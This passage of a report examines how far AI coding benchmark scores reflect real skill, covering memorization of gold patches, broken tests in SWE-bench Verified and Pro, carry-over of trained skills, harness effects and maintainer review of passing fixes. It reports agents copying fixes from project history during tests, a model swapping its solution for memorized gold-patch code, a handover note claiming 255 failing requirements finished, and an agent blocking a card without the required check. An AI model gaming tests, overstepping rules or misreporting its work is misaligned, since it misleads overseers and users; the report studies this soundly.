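An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), had tried to make that distinction. It gave ten models only the text of an issue and the project's name, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model named a correct file for 76% of Verified tasks, but no model got above 53% on tasks from popular projects outside SWE-bench. The gap remained when the researchers left out issues that mentioned a file path. But the people who built Verified had removed tasks with vague descriptions, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess.

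Liang and colleagues' second test controls better for familiarity with a project. They deleted the functions that a fix had changed, asked models to write them again, and measured what share of the five-token sequences in the output matched the real code (a token is a word or part of one). The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. General knowledge of Django should help with both, so the difference suggests that models remembered the older code. In a third test, models saw only the lines just before a fix and had to write what came next. They reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks, though some blocks may have been short enough to guess.

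Comparing a model's fix with the gold patch is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether the model has seen the patch, as Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker*. A skilled model may produce the same fix without having seen it, because some issues have only one sensible fix, and a model that does remember the patch may write it differently. Wu and colleagues instead first ask a model to complete snippets that recur in a project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If it completes enough of them exactly, they infer that its training data included the project. They then check whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

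The first stage is a standard statistical test. Let P₀ be the chance that a model which had never seen the project would complete a snippet correctly. The probability of k or more correct completions out of n is then

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets from n. If P₀ is 0.1, such a model would complete two snippets out of 20 on average, and seven or more only about once in 400 tries. The calculation treats the snippets as independent, which is only roughly true of code from one project.

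Wu and colleagues checked the whole method on three open models with known training data. Given a contaminated task and a clean one, it ranked the contaminated task as more suspicious about 90% of the time. They then recalculated the scores of leading entries on Verified and a similar benchmark in several programming languages. Leaving out the contaminated tasks cut success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% of their original value. The cut shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, so newer models seem to depend less on memory. The remaining tasks may also be harder for unrelated reasons, because someone later removed or rewrote the fixes for most of them.

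Chen and colleagues used software to make familiar projects look unfamiliar. It renamed files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reworded the issues, reordered definitions and rewrote some code without changing what it did. These changes lowered the share of Verified tasks that four models solved by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change. In one Django task, an agent arrived at the same fix in both versions but took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the altered one.

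Part of this loss may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder, even for a model that had not memorized the answers. Experienced Django programmers would also be slower if someone renamed everything, and `LedgerSuite` is a less descriptive name than `QuerySet` for a set of database queries. To check for this, Chen and colleagues applied the changes to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.3%. This suggests the changes did not make the tasks harder, but the model solved only about 19 of them, so the check could easily have missed a drop of a few points.

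Developers can screen their own models with access to every attempt. Anthropic did this in the system card, or technical report, that it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, which means it passed about 470 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit had confirmed faults in 82 tasks, leaving 418, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones.

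Anthropic had another model compare each fix with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the fix came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models being compared, Anthropic dropped the task for all of them. At its main setting, this screening removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests. Before screening, Mythos Preview led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro. Screening narrowed the lead by at most 3.5 points on any of the three tests.

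Anthropic did find signs of memorization. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote and tested its own solution, then replaced it with the exact helper functions from the gold patch. It may also have memorized some of the harder tasks that Anthropic removed. Anthropic has an interest in clearing its own model, and a search for copied text can miss a remembered idea. But its result fits Wu and colleagues' finding that contamination adds less to the scores of newer models. The result is about the gap between two models, and memorization could have raised both models' scores.

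### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because, when it questioned models about the benchmark, it found fewer and milder leaks. No model had produced a complete gold patch word for word. The best score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3% when OpenAI published its audit of them on July 8 (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

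This time OpenAI began with software that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each task in its project, where they could run the tests and read nearby code. This helped them judge whether a programmer could have worked out a missing requirement. After several rounds, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before they looked at the software's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI used these two results to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

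The faults included tests that were too strict or too weak to catch incomplete work, and task descriptions that left out requirements or misled the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the library catalog OpenLibrary. The description asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

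Other audits of the same 731 tasks produced different totals because they applied different standards. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100, and kept the 461 tasks that scored at least 80. It rejected the other 37%, but its aim was to find good tests rather than to count broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of the benchmark, describes audits that flagged 200 tasks, the same number that OpenAI's agents flagged using a different method. Its developers repaired many faulty tasks and kept 642 in all.

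A language model auditing a benchmark can also make the error of flagging a faulty task for the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an experiment that compared models' flags with faults that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. Counting every flagged task as a success overstated the auditors' detection rate for known faults by up to 54 percentage points. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers agreed with the agents about the type of fault in 74% of cases.

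Zhang and colleagues required stronger evidence in their audit of SWE-Gym, counting a test as too strict only if it had rejected a reasonable alternative fix in an actual run. They still used a model to judge which fixes were reasonable, but anyone who disagrees can inspect the rejected code.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Faulty tests can raise or lower scores, so an audit that concentrates on failures can give a lopsided picture. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong published the day after OpenAI recommended Pro, describes a Claude-assisted review of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Weak tests were the most common fault. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, the agent had to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked the new feature. Another task, from flipt, a tool for switching software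 features on and off, had a test that required the wrong answer. Flipt's programmers had once made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test.

The startup Datacurve measured both kinds of error in May 2026, when it launched a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve picked 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each attempt solved the problem. Pro's automated grader passed wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and failed correct ones 24% of the time. The rates on Datacurve's own benchmark were 0.3% and 1.1%.

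VentureBeat adds the two Pro rates together and concludes that the grader was wrong on about a third of attempts. If both rates are shares of all attempts, as that sum implies, Pro understated the models' average success rate by 24 − 8.5 = 15.5 points. A score can be too low even when many of its passes are undeserved. The audit was small, its judge was a language model, and Datacurve had a product to promote, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

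Datacurve also found a leak unrelated to training. Each Pro workspace came with the project's complete history, including the later commit (a saved change) that contained the human fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up that commit and copied from it in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts. This accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did it. These percentages are imprecise because they come from roughly 90 reviewed attempts per model. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June because of this leak. The leak is easy to close, and when Epoch AI runs Verified, it deletes the history that follows each issue and blocks access to the internet.

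These errors matter most when they affect some models more than others. An overly strict test penalizes a model that writes its own solution but not one that remembers the required function name. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass. Weak tests can also change the rankings. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 entries, and every entry changed rank.

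### Points earned on broken tasks

OpenAI's figures for Pro also put a minimum on how much of the top score came from broken tasks. If a share b of the tasks is broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 1 − b to the score. A model with a score of s must therefore have earned at least

s − (1 − b)

on broken ones. For the top score of 80.3%, this gives:

| Source of the estimate | Tasks judged broken | Most that sound tasks can contribute | Least that broken tasks contribute |
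|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6 points | 7.7 points |
| OpenAI's rounded figure | 30% | 70 points | 10.3 points |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9 points | 14.4 points |

These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task, which is unlikely. If 30% of the tasks are broken and the model solved 90% of the sound ones, it earned 63 points on sound tasks and 17.3 on broken ones, which means it passed more than half of the broken tasks.

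Weak tests are the simplest explanation, because they make a task easier to pass than a sound one. But if OpenAI's labels are right, weak tests can't explain all of the points. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the problem the engineers named most often. Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 5.0 of the 14.4 points came from tasks with other main faults. The agents put the share with weak tests at 4.1%, so at least 3.6 of the 7.7 points came from tasks with other main faults.

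A capable agent can pass some of the remaining tasks honestly. If a project names its functions consistently, an agent that reads the surrounding code may choose the name that a hidden test requires. If a description can be read in two ways, the agent may pick the right one by luck. Reviewers may also have called a task broken when its requirements were only hard to infer. An agent could also have cheated without relying on its training data, by copying the fix from the project's history during the test.

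Memorization is only one possible explanation for the points earned on broken tasks, so those points are a reason to look for contamination but don't prove it. An investigator would have to read the successful attempts one by one for evidence like GPT-5.2's recall of `edit_only`. The calculation doesn't set an upper limit on contamination either, because a model can also memorize the answers to sound tasks.

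## Testing whether trained skills carry over to other tasks

Even without leaked answers or faulty tests, a score measures performance on only one kind of task. An agent trained to fix Python bugs may also get better at writing tests or handling spreadsheets, or it may get worse. Carry-over here means improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks. Researchers also call it transfer or generalization.

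Researchers test whether trained skills carry over in two main ways. They can train a model on one kind of task, then compare its performance on other kinds with that of a copy that didn't get the training. This isolates the effect of the training but requires access to the model's weights, so the experiments use open models. Researchers can also test a finished model on the same skill under new conditions, such as newer tasks, private code, another programming language, a different harness or vaguer instructions. This works with commercial models too, but a drop in the score doesn't show what caused it.

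The test tasks need to come from outside the training environment. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) explain that tasks set aside from the same collection share its tools, templates and graders, so a model that has only learned the environment's quirks will also do well on them. Their training run raised the score on 40 such tasks by 17.5 points, but raised scores on five outside benchmarks by only 2.8 to 9.6.

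### Training on one kind of task

For that run, the researchers, from the data company Surge AI, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. Some tasks used a command-line terminal, but none was a software-engineering task. The model's score on the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro nevertheless rose from 20.5% to 26.3% after training, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

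The agent also worked differently on SWE-bench Pro after training. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. These habits would help with many kinds of work, but the agent may have picked up some of them from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, whose successful attempts it first imitated, rather than from the office tasks. Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once and don't claim that the gains are statistically significant.

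A later experiment at Surge AI started from a much stronger programmer. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks, of which 1,000 asked for changes to real code projects and 700 for work in a terminal. They used reinforcement learning alone, with partial credit for each requirement met and no reward if the agent broke existing behavior. They then tested the model on six outside benchmarks:

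| Benchmark | Tasks | Difference from the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Same format, other tasks | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Unfamiliar harness | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Corrected edition of version 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
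| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Projects lasting hours, unfamiliar harness | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model improved least on SWE-bench Pro, which has the same format as most of the training tasks. If the model had mainly learned that format's conventions, its gain on Pro should have been among the largest. However, many of Pro's tasks are broken, which may have left less room for improvement.

The researchers compared the two versions' attempts at the same tasks to see what had changed. Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. One task listed 20 requirements, and the 18th was to attach two functions to a particular object. The original model built nearly the entire feature but put those functions elsewhere, so 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137.

 

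The researchers read only tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so these cases illustrate the improvement but don't measure it. They also ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. The original model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE when Surge AI ran it, compared with the published 31.0%. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon amounts to four tasks. The improvement across the benchmarks combined is still statistically significant, including on those released after Surge AI had collected its training tasks. Surge AI built the training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

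Other experiments found losses. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained to imitate successful attempts from different practice sets. SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith all train models to fix issues. Hybrid-Gym contains none of the three tested tasks. Its tasks are finding a function from a description, locating the code behind an issue, tracing what a function calls, and rewriting a deleted function.

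| Practice set | Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Practice with SWE-Gym nearly tripled the score for fixing issues but cut the score for writing tests by more than two-thirds. A buyer who saw only the Verified score would have missed this drop. Practice with SWE-smith didn't cause it, perhaps because SWE-smith's attempts come from 128 projects, while the other two issue-fixing sets each use about ten. In a separate experiment with 500 practice attempts, Xie and colleagues found that practicing on more projects helped, but practicing on the benchmark's own projects did not.

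They also trained an agent on short, self-contained programming problems. This did little to improve its ability to fix issues in real projects, even when they placed each problem inside a repository so that the agent used the same tools. The result partly supports Sutskever's comparison of models with a student who only practices competitive programming, though the experiment used a small set of easy test tasks.

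Losses can be larger when the tasks have less in common. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on one text-based environment at a time. Training on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, raised the model's success rate there by 47.2 percentage points but lowered its success rate on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 34.4% to 15.2%. Its score on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban barely changed. The model had learned to use WebShop in a short training run just before the experiment, so that skill may have been unusually easy to lose.

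Adding irrelevant details to the household scenes, such as the color of a wall, reduced the damage to other skills. The model still scored 23.8% on WebShop and improved just as much at the chores. Liu and colleagues think the extra details force a model to pick out what matters instead of relying on patterns specific to one environment. Realism mattered less than they expected, since practice on Sokoban generally preserved other skills better than practice on the more lifelike chores. However, four environments are too few to establish a rule.

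Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked for the same pattern in models that other people had trained. They compared 18 open models with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose 2.87 points in the fields the training covered and fell 3.19 points elsewhere. They then trained a small model separately on mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy questions. Training on either mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but did not reliably help in fields such as law and finance. These tests used single questions rather than long agent tasks.

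The Surge AI experiments may have avoided such losses because they used much larger models and trained only a small set of added weights, which tends to preserve existing abilities. They also tested only coding and tool use, so they could have missed a decline in law or medicine. Together, the experiments suggest that habits such as exploring a project, following every requirement and checking the result can carry over widely, while knowledge of a field carries over much less. Narrow practice can also weaken related skills.

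### Keeping the skill and changing the surroundings

Testing a model on tasks whose fixes were written after its training ended is a simple way to rule out memorized answers. Liang and colleagues used newer issues this way to measure memorization. A drop in the share of tasks solved would be harder to interpret, since newer issues may also be more difficult.

Scale AI's secret tasks in SWE-bench Pro allow a similar comparison if they are as hard as the public ones. A lower score on the tasks from startups would be harder to interpret, because private business code may also be organized differently. Tests in other programming languages have the same problem. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a study of a coding model, uses 300 tasks in nine languages to test whether skills carry over, but a model could fail the Rust tasks because it is weak in Rust, even if it is good at finding bugs.

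Meta built a private benchmark from its programmers' own requests to an AI assistant. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe how they made it:

1. They found conversations in which a programmer made one request and the resulting code entered Meta's codebase.
2. They removed that code from the current version of the codebase, leaving everything else in place.
3. Language models discarded requests that tests couldn't check, and tests unrelated to the change.
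4. The researchers ran the remaining tests three times without the change and kept those that failed on the third run. The earlier runs absorbed failures caused by Meta's computing systems.

The resulting benchmark, Harvest, has 132 tasks, many of them in Hack, a language developed at Meta. It keeps the programmers' original wording, which often assumes knowledge of internal tools. One request begins with "the power search filter is not working properly". Refactoring and new-feature tasks are more common than bug fixes.

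Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the Harvest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point, too close to rank the three. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, about 23 points higher than on Harvest. The two tests differ in language, harness, wording and kind of work, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the Verified score comes from targeted training.

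Harvest may even be easier than the work it represents, because it includes only requests that led to accepted code after a single message. This leaves out many of the cases where the assistant failed or needed correction. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a benchmark that draws on longer exchanges. Its task descriptions cover whole episodes of work and capture substantially more of what users wanted than the opening message does. The best combination of model and harness solved 39.3% of its 242 tasks.

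A change of harness can matter as much as a change of task. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, ran six models through ten scenarios, including game development and research, in their own harness and in those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Researchers' harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
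| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Li and colleagues call this a home-field advantage. GPT-5.2 leads Claude by 6.6 points in their harness, but Claude leads by 12.6 when each model runs in its maker's harness. The evidence for a general rule is thin, though, because GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's harness and nobody tested Gemini in a Google harness. Two models from other companies also did best in Anthropic's harness. Their developers may have trained them for it, or it may just suit them. A customer who uses Claude in Anthropic's harness gets the benefit whatever its cause, but shouldn't expect the same performance in another product.

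Instructions at work are also messier than those in most benchmarks. For *AgentGym2* (2026), Xi, Yang and colleagues ran some tasks in both a tidy and a realistic form. GPT-5's score fell from 61.7% to 49.6% when it had to find key information in files instead of receiving it directly. Its score fell from 53.6% to 46.8% when it had to discover the right tools, and from 48.1% to 40.7% when the request contained the kind of errors a user might make when misremembering details. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored lower under all three changes, dropping from 33.3% to 18.7% when it had to find the information itself.

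Each comparison uses the same underlying tasks, so the added obstacles probably caused the drops. The results show that tidy tests overstate performance on messy requests. They don't necessarily mean that the models had overfitted to tidy requests, since the obstacles would slow a person down too. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Telling overfitting from a harder test

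A model's score can drop sharply between two versions of a benchmark even if its developer didn't train it for the older one. Before Surge AI's training, Kimi K2.7 Code solved 67.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1.4% of Terminal-Bench 3. Training for the older version could explain that drop, but the newer tasks are also longer and harder, and the two tests used different harnesses.

A better test compares the model with a rival of equal general ability, as measured by benchmarks that neither developer targeted. If A is the suspect model and B the rival, then

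excess fall = (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score).

Suppose A falls from 80% to 45% and B from 70% to 45%. The new test is harder for both, but A falls 10 points further, as we would expect if targeted training had added 10 points to A's old score. If B had also fallen 35 points, the drop would give no reason to suspect A in particular.

Small benchmarks make this hard to detect. With 500 tasks in the old test and 132 in the new one, the standard error of the excess fall would be about 6.7 points if the four scores varied independently. The real error is probably smaller, since both models take the same tests, but a 10-point difference from one rival would still be weak evidence. Comparing the model with several rivals on several new benchmarks would give stronger evidence. The comparison also misses overfitting that all the models share, because if every developer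 has trained equally hard for the old test, all their models' scores will fall by similar amounts.

Finding a rival of exactly equal ability is difficult, but researchers can estimate what one would score. Guo, Xu and colleagues did something similar with 15 commercial and open models in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026). They collected scores for seven general abilities, such as reasoning, using knowledge and following format instructions. They then graded 1,451 attempts at the banking tasks in τ²-Bench, a customer service simulation, on seven operations, including planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress and recovering from errors.

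The researchers predicted the operation scores of each developer's models from their general abilities, using a statistical model fitted only to other developers' models. They call the actual score minus the predicted score a capability realization gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an overall operation score of 54.8 against a prediction of 68.5, a gap of −13.7. Claude Fable 5 scored 8.0 points above its prediction, and two other Claude models scored more than 5 points above theirs.

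When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two groups with no shared scenarios, the models' overall gaps ranked similarly in both, with a correlation of 0.80 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84). For gaps in recovering from errors, the correlation was only 0.01. The researchers also restarted three models from identical points in saved conversations. Gemini broke the bank's rules at least once at 6 of 18 points, GLM-5.2 at 3 and Claude Fable 5 at 1. At one of these points, Gemini repeatedly put a permanent block on a stolen card without the required identity check.

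The predictions were weak, with an average error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.9 for guessing the average of the other models. Guo and colleagues chose a key setting after trying several values. When an automatic procedure chose it instead, the error rose to 8.0, worse than guessing. The five models with the highest operation scores also had the five largest positive gaps, so the stable ranking may largely reflect which models are good at banking tasks.

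The study also did not examine how developers had trained the models. Gemini's shortfall could come from too little training on customer service just as easily as from too much training on other tests. To look for overfitting, researchers could calculate the same gaps between predicted and actual scores on a widely targeted benchmark and on a new test of the same skill. If a model beat its prediction on the old benchmark but not on the new test, that would be much stronger evidence of overfitting than a drop in score alone.

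## Grading agents' work by the standards of the job

Nearly all the tests of carry-over relied on an automated grader, as the original benchmarks do. A more direct way to check the grading is to show changes that passed to the people who would decide whether to accept them at work. In an open-source project, those people are the maintainers, who also care whether a change is documented, follows the project's style and will be easy to modify later. If they reject changes that passed, the score overstates how much of the agent's output the project could use.

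### A first review of 18 issues

METR tried this on a small scale in August 2025. It took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from a JavaScript library called stdlib-js. One was a request for a function that cuts text by the characters a reader sees, so it never splits an emoji in half. The projects' programmers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

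METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness and hid the tests from it. The agent's attempts passed all the tests 38% of the time (±19 points, 95% confidence interval). METR's researchers then read 15 of the resulting changes and judged that the project couldn't merge any of them without substantial extra work.

Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one didn't do what the issue asked. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on an average issue. This estimate is rough because the people who made it were not the maintainers and judged by comparing the work with the human solution. Both projects also have stricter standards than much commercial code.

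METR suggested that training may contribute to the pattern. Verifiable rewards cover only what a program can check, so agents might do better on those parts of a job than on the rest. METR couldn't test this idea because the study had no comparison model trained in another way. An agent might also neglect the documentation because nobody had made the project's customs clear to it. METR saw partial progress on these softer goals and thought agents might be improving at them about as fast as at the rest. The issues came from METR's trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and METR suggested that the unfinished work was part of the reason for the slowdown.

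### Maintainers review 296 changes

For the larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier.

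METR put each change into a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. METR didn't reveal whether a person or a model had written the change, although a maintainer might have guessed from the style or remembered the original fix. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them the changes had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than the one in 2025.

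Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject all the changes that had failed. It checked this assumption with the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. METR's results changed little when it corrected for the errors it found. OpenAI's audit of Verified found overly strict tests much more often, but it looked only at tasks that were difficult for a strong model. METR hadn't picked its 31 changes at random either, so neither result gives the error rate for the whole benchmark.

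### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though every one of them had once been good enough to merge. On average, they rated these fixes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters on which reviewers differ. A model shouldn't lose points for failing a standard that merged human work also fails a third of the time. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by the human one:

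adjusted merge rate = model's merge rate / human merge rate.

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes and 68% of merged human fixes, the model's adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The automated grader passes all the human fixes, so the same adjustment doesn't change its scores.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models averaged roughly 58% with the automated grader and 23% with the maintainers, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjusted figure is better for comparing agents with people, while the raw figure is the relevant one for estimating how many of an agent's first attempts these maintainers would accept.

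The adjustment has weaknesses of its own. It treats every acceptance as deserved. Suppose instead that maintainers accept 68% of good changes and, by oversight, 10% of bad ones. If q is the share of a model's changes that are good, a merge rate of 34% then means

0.34 = 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q),

so q is about 41% rather than 50%. The human merge rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere between about 16 and 30 points. METR's own intervals leave out this uncertainty. Finally, if some maintainers recognized the human fixes and waved them through, 68% is too high and the models deserve somewhat better adjusted scores. None of these corrections is large enough to close the gap.

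### Why maintainers rejected fixes that passed

METR sorted the rejections by their main cause. Some changes didn't solve the problem in the issue, some solved it but broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix differed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more fixes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where a fix that passed the tests didn't properly solve the problem.
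- Claude Opus 4 passed the automated grader more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 60 reviewed passes against 51. Maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the tasks it newly passed had poor code.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in the quality of its code.
- GPT-5 passed about as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

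From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the benchmark score rose but the amount of mergeable work barely did, which a buyer would want to know. Sonnet 4.5 then passed automated grading on only three more of the reviewed tasks than Opus 4, although its code had improved by much more than that.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded automatically and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. Most Verified tasks take less than an hour, so the curves were fitted to a narrow range of task lengths, and METR trusts the direction of the difference more than its size.

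Whether the gap is growing is much less clear. The maintainers' adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap was narrowing. METR rightly calls this weak evidence of a growing gap.

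METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments, while a human programmer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and later ones may do better. The results therefore show only that scores overstate how often a first attempt would be merged, so a model that solves 60% of Verified would have had fewer than 60% of its first attempts merged.

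### When every part has to work

Maintainers in METR's study judged small repairs. Larger assignments create another kind of gap, because an agent can do most of the work correctly and still not finish. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) places agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues and gives them 101 assignments in 101 real code projects. Private tests are used to grade the work, but the agent has to find out what to build, as a new employee would.

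An agent gets a handoff note of about 200 words and eight hours to complete the assignment. The remaining requirements are spread across about six colleagues on average, and across documents, chat histories and old change requests that sometimes contradict each other. The technology writer Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

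| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Simple probability explains much of the distance between the two columns. If an assignment has n requirements and the agent meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the assignment with probability pⁿ. Completion falls quickly as the number of requirements grows:

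| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 5 met | All of 20 met |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 9.9% | 0.01% |
| 79% | 30.8% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% |

The same arithmetic applies to shorter jobs. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the news site Paktechstan, reports that agents building payment systems for the company Stripe scored 78.1% on average but passed every check in 29.4% of their runs.

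But independent failures can't fully explain the results of SWE-CoWork. Lei and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start, which raised its share of tests passed to nearly 79%. According to the table, this should have tripled the completion rate with five independent requirements, but the number of completed assignments didn't change. Most of the unfinished assignments must therefore have contained at least one test that the agent failed even when it knew what to build.

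Cornelißen reports that in the runs analyzed, Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right person first but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one the agent knew about but hadn't implemented correctly. Its handover notes listed 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests.

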